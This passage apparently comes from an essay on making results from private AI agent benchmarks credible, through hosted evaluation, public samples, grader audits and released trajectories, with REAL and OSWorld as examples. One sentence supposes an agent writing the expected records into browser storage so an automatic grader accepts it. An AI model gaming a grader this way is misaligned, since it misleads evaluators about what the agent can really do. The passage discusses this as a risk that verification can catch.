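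Commercial value probably explains much of the secrecy. A supplier can't sell tasks that everyone can download, and a buyer may want environments that its competitors do not have. These reasons are legitimate, but they do not make scores from those environments more credible. A supplier can still publish its graders' measured error rates without releasing any tasks.

Hosting cost is the least convincing reason not to release an environment, because publishing the code costs little and whoever runs it can pay for the computers. Garg and colleagues host the REAL websites because earlier benchmarks required each research group to set up its own servers. This makes testing easier, but the benchmark stops working if the host shuts down. The work of supporting users is a more serious concern, since XLANG Lab had to deal with about 300 reported issues after OSWorld's release. But those reports also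 led to repairs, and a private benchmark may contain just as many faults with fewer people to find them.

### Ways to make private results more credible

Each of the following measures restores some of what outsiders lose when developers keep an environment private.

| Measure | What it restores | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted evaluation | All agents can face the same tasks and grader | Grader errors, and changes by the host between tests |
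| Private test with a public sample | Outsiders can inspect some tasks and graders | Whether the sample resembles the rest |
| Outside audit of the graders | An independent estimate of their error rates | Why an agent improved, and any later changes to the graders |
| Released trajectories | Outsiders can regrade attempts and study failures | State that the recordings do not contain |
| Partial release | Outsiders can run some of the environments | Results from the others |
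| Confirmation on an open benchmark | Evidence that the improvement extends beyond the private tasks | The cause of the improvement, and training on the open tasks |

Hosted evaluation works best if the host runs the agent or checks how it behaved. REAL's developers manually verify submissions before adding them to the leaderboard. This could catch an agent that wrote the expected records directly into the browser's storage, which the automatic grader might accept. The host should also keep old versions available, or scores from different months may not be comparable.

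How much a public sample reveals depends on who chooses it. Suppose an outsider draws n tasks at random, checks their graders and finds no fault. With 95% confidence, the share of faulty graders in the full collection is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 tasks this limit is 1.5%, but for five it is 45%. The formula does not apply if the supplier picks the sample, because the supplier may have picked its best work. A supplier could publish a checksum of the full task list and then let the outsider choose task numbers from it at random, so that nobody could replace a bad task unnoticed.

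Besides inspecting a sample, an auditor who signs a non-disclosure agreement can plant known faults in finished work and review a random selection of recorded passes and failures. About 200 true failures would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 5% to within 3 percentage points. A supplier that pays the auditor should agree in advance to publish the result, whatever it is. The result applies only to the version the auditor tested.

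Anyone can check released recordings for mistakes in the verdicts, and a table of verdicts is useful even without recordings. A Stanford page on *OSWorld 2.0* lists 1,835 results for individual tasks, from eight systems under 21 conditions. A complete table would have 2,268 entries, one for each of 108 tasks under each condition, so about a fifth seem to be missing. Along with recordings, developers should save the files and databases as they were at the end of each attempt. If the benchmark is static, they may prefer to delay releasing successful attempts, because others could copy them.

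Pandya and colleagues used five applications for reinforcement learning but released only the lodging site and the code-hosting site. Each application had 25 held-out tasks, so these two cover at most 50 of the 125 tasks behind the reported improvement. Outsiders can inspect the two sites' graders and try other models on the tasks, but they can't reproduce the reported score without the trained model.

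Testing a model on open benchmarks can reveal limits that don't show up in private environments. When Pandya and colleagues increased training attempts from 6,400 to 20,000, the model's average score in their own environments kept rising. But its WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and its Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%.

The open test also has to be large enough to detect the effect. After the researchers added the imitation code-hosting site to the training, the model's score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. These percentages fit 24 and 26 successes out of 41, a gain of two tasks. Releasing the weights would let other groups test the model on hundreds more tasks.
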